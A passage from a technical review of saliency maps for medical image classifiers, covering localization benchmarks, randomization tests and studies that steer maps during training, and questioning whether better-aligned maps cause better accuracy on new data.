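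| Source of the map | Air around the lungs | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (a smoothed version of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all markings in the training and validation data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row is the most informative. It comes from a single picture of where the disease usually appears, used for every patient without a classifier. On the pneumonia images, only XRAI, which adds up integrated-gradients scores within segments of the image, did better than this picture. A map can therefore look anatomically sensible just because lungs are always in about the same place. The last row is a less fair comparison, since those networks learned from doctors' markings and the classifiers learned only from labels.

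XRAI located disease best, but it failed the randomization test on both sets of images. Even after Arun and colleagues randomized all the network's weights, XRAI's maps stayed more similar to the originals than two different patients' maps usually are to each other. Good agreement with anatomy may therefore come partly from how a method groups pixels rather than from what the network learned.

Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two separately trained networks with the same design. For air around the lungs, the average SSIM between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. If the two networks classify patients about equally well, as Arun and colleagues assume, at least some of the differences between their maps are unrelated to accuracy.

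A poor localization score alone doesn't show whether the model or the saliency method is at fault. A model that detects air around the lungs by finding the chest tube will score low if the saliency method is faithful, because the map marks the tube. A model that relies on the air itself may score just as low if the method is unfaithful, and rejecting that model because of its map would be a mistake.

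A sound model with a faithful map can also score badly, because a classifier doesn't need to use all of a lesion. Suppose it recognises an enlarged heart from the heart's outer edge, which makes up a fifth of the heart's area. A perfect map of that model would have an IoU of 0.2 with a radiologist's outline of the heart. Coarse maps lower the score further on small findings. A nodule 16 pixels wide fills only a quarter of a 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell, so even a map that marks exactly the right cell has an IoU of 0.25. A benchmark of this kind tests whether maps find disease, but it uses no images from a new hospital, so it doesn't test whether the model will keep finding disease elsewhere.

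### Training that steers the maps

Several recent studies report that networks do better on new data when training pushes their saliency maps towards the right region or away from the wrong one. If the changes in the maps caused these gains, a map that highlights the right anatomy would be better evidence of accuracy on new data than the results of Viviano and colleagues suggest.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks side by side. One predicts the label and the other predicts a known confounder, such as the background of a photograph. The training loss is

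$$\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal L_{\text{confounder}}+\lambda_s\,S\big(M_{\text{label}},M_{\text{confounder}}\big)$$

where $S$ measures the similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps. The penalty encourages the first network to look where the second one doesn't, so nobody has to draw masks.

eX2L's largest gain was on the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures in which each breed's backgrounds differ between training and test. Medina and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst combination of breed and background. Ordinary training reached 54.9%, and eX2L reached 66.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs. GroupDRO, which trains a network to improve accuracy on its worst group without using saliency maps, reached 54.4%. But the gain depended on how eX2L measured similarity, and with three of the four other measures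 they tried, it did worse than ordinary training.

In some tests, the way training images were drawn had a larger effect than the maps. eX2L draws equally from every combination of label and background, which by itself weakens the shortcut. On Waterbirds, photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, one version of eX2L had a worst-group accuracy in validation of 53.4% with random draws and 85.7% with balanced draws. GroupDRO, which also used balanced draws but no map penalty, reached 86.0% on the Waterbirds test images, compared with 87.5% for the best version of eX2L. With a larger network on Spawrious, eX2L's lead over GroupDRO shrank to 2.8 points. Ordinary training with balanced draws would have tested the effect of sampling directly, but ordinary training used random draws.

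The penalty can also fail because it adjusts both networks, so the confounder network can reduce the overlap by moving its own map. If a picture shows a beach on both sides of a dog, the confounder network can use the sand on the left and the label network the sand on the right. Their maps would then not overlap, even though both networks relied on the background.

In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to focus its heatmaps on the lungs. A second network learns to distinguish the heatmaps from real lung masks, while the classifier learns to produce heatmaps that the second network misclassifies as masks. For DenseNet-121, the F1 score for four diagnoses rose from 0.898 to 0.926, and the share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 0.325 to 0.270. Both measures improved for all nine network designs tested.

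This is consistent evidence that the training works on the study's data, but the heatmaps did not predict well which design was more accurate. Among the nine designs before steering, the rank correlation between the share of attention outside the lungs and the F1 score was only −0.22. The design with the least attention outside the lungs had the third-lowest F1 score. After steering, some errors came with heatmaps that covered too little of the lung.

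All the images came from one public collection, so the study doesn't measure accuracy at a new hospital. The scores may also be too high, because the researchers balanced the classes by adding flipped, rotated and blurred copies of X-rays before they divided the data. This could put copies of the same X-ray in both the training and test sets. Most cells in a deep network's last layer also respond to a wide area of the image, so a heatmap can lie inside the lungs while the features under it still carry information from the borders.

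The third study has a test closer to practice. In *Improving Clinical Generalization of Pressure Ulcer Stage Classification Through Saliency-Guided Data Augmentation*, Choi, Rhee and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find pressure ulcers in photographs and grade them from stage 1 to stage 4. Nurses who tried it reported that it struggled with healing wounds. The researchers then painted white specks and lines on 296 of the photographs to imitate ointment, gauze and tape. They used saliency maps to keep most of the paint away from the areas the model relied on to judge the stage.

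After further training with the painted photographs, accuracy on 38 new hospital images rose from 0.75 to 0.89. But mean average precision on the internal validation set, which measures how well the model finds and grades ulcers, fell from 0.96 to 0.85. Choosing the model by its internal score would therefore have meant rejecting the better one for hospital use. With only 38 images, the improvement is five or six more correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy is about 76% to 96%. Choi and colleagues also describe their data as coming from a single institution, so the new images may not be a strictly external test.

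The study used the maps only to decide where to paint on the photographs. They showed the average strength of a layer's features at each point, which indicates where the network is active but not what determines the stage it predicts. The study did not compare this with painting at random, so the gain may simply come from training on photographs that look more like those taken on a ward. In the examples shown, the maps after the second round of training were broader and covered more of the picture's white areas. Someone who expected a good map to stay on the wound might have judged them worse than the earlier ones.

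### Whether better maps caused the gains

In work on ordinary photographs, it is also unclear whether better-aligned saliency maps cause better accuracy on new data. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a network to align its maps with regions that a second component has learned to treat as relevant. After training on one photograph collection, LabelMe, the network was 96.6% accurate on another, Caltech101, compared with 91.9% for the best alternative. The paper attributes the gain to this alignment. But steering a map always adds a penalty to the training, which can act as a general regularizer, and often brings in extra information such as masks or background labels. Either could also improve accuracy.

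One useful control would steer the maps towards the wrong place, for instance by using masks from randomly chosen other patients. If accuracy on new data rose just as much, the location of the maps would not explain the gain. Another control removes the background from the image. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which trains networks to keep their relevance maps off the background, includes such a comparison on COVID-19 X-rays, using a program that isolates the lungs before the image is classified. Viviano and colleagues' masked training is a similar control, and in their site task it did at least as well on the test images as the methods that acted on gradients or internal features.

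Even if steering does work by moving a network's attention, that would show only that removing a shortcut in a known place helps when the shortcut fails, which is a narrower claim than developers usually make. A model whose map already marks the right organ could still make wrong predictions from that organ in a new population. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports better accuracy on most pairs of training and test sources, but warns that keeping explanations consistent may make a model less flexible when the features that truly indicate a label differ between sources, as they do under conditional shift.
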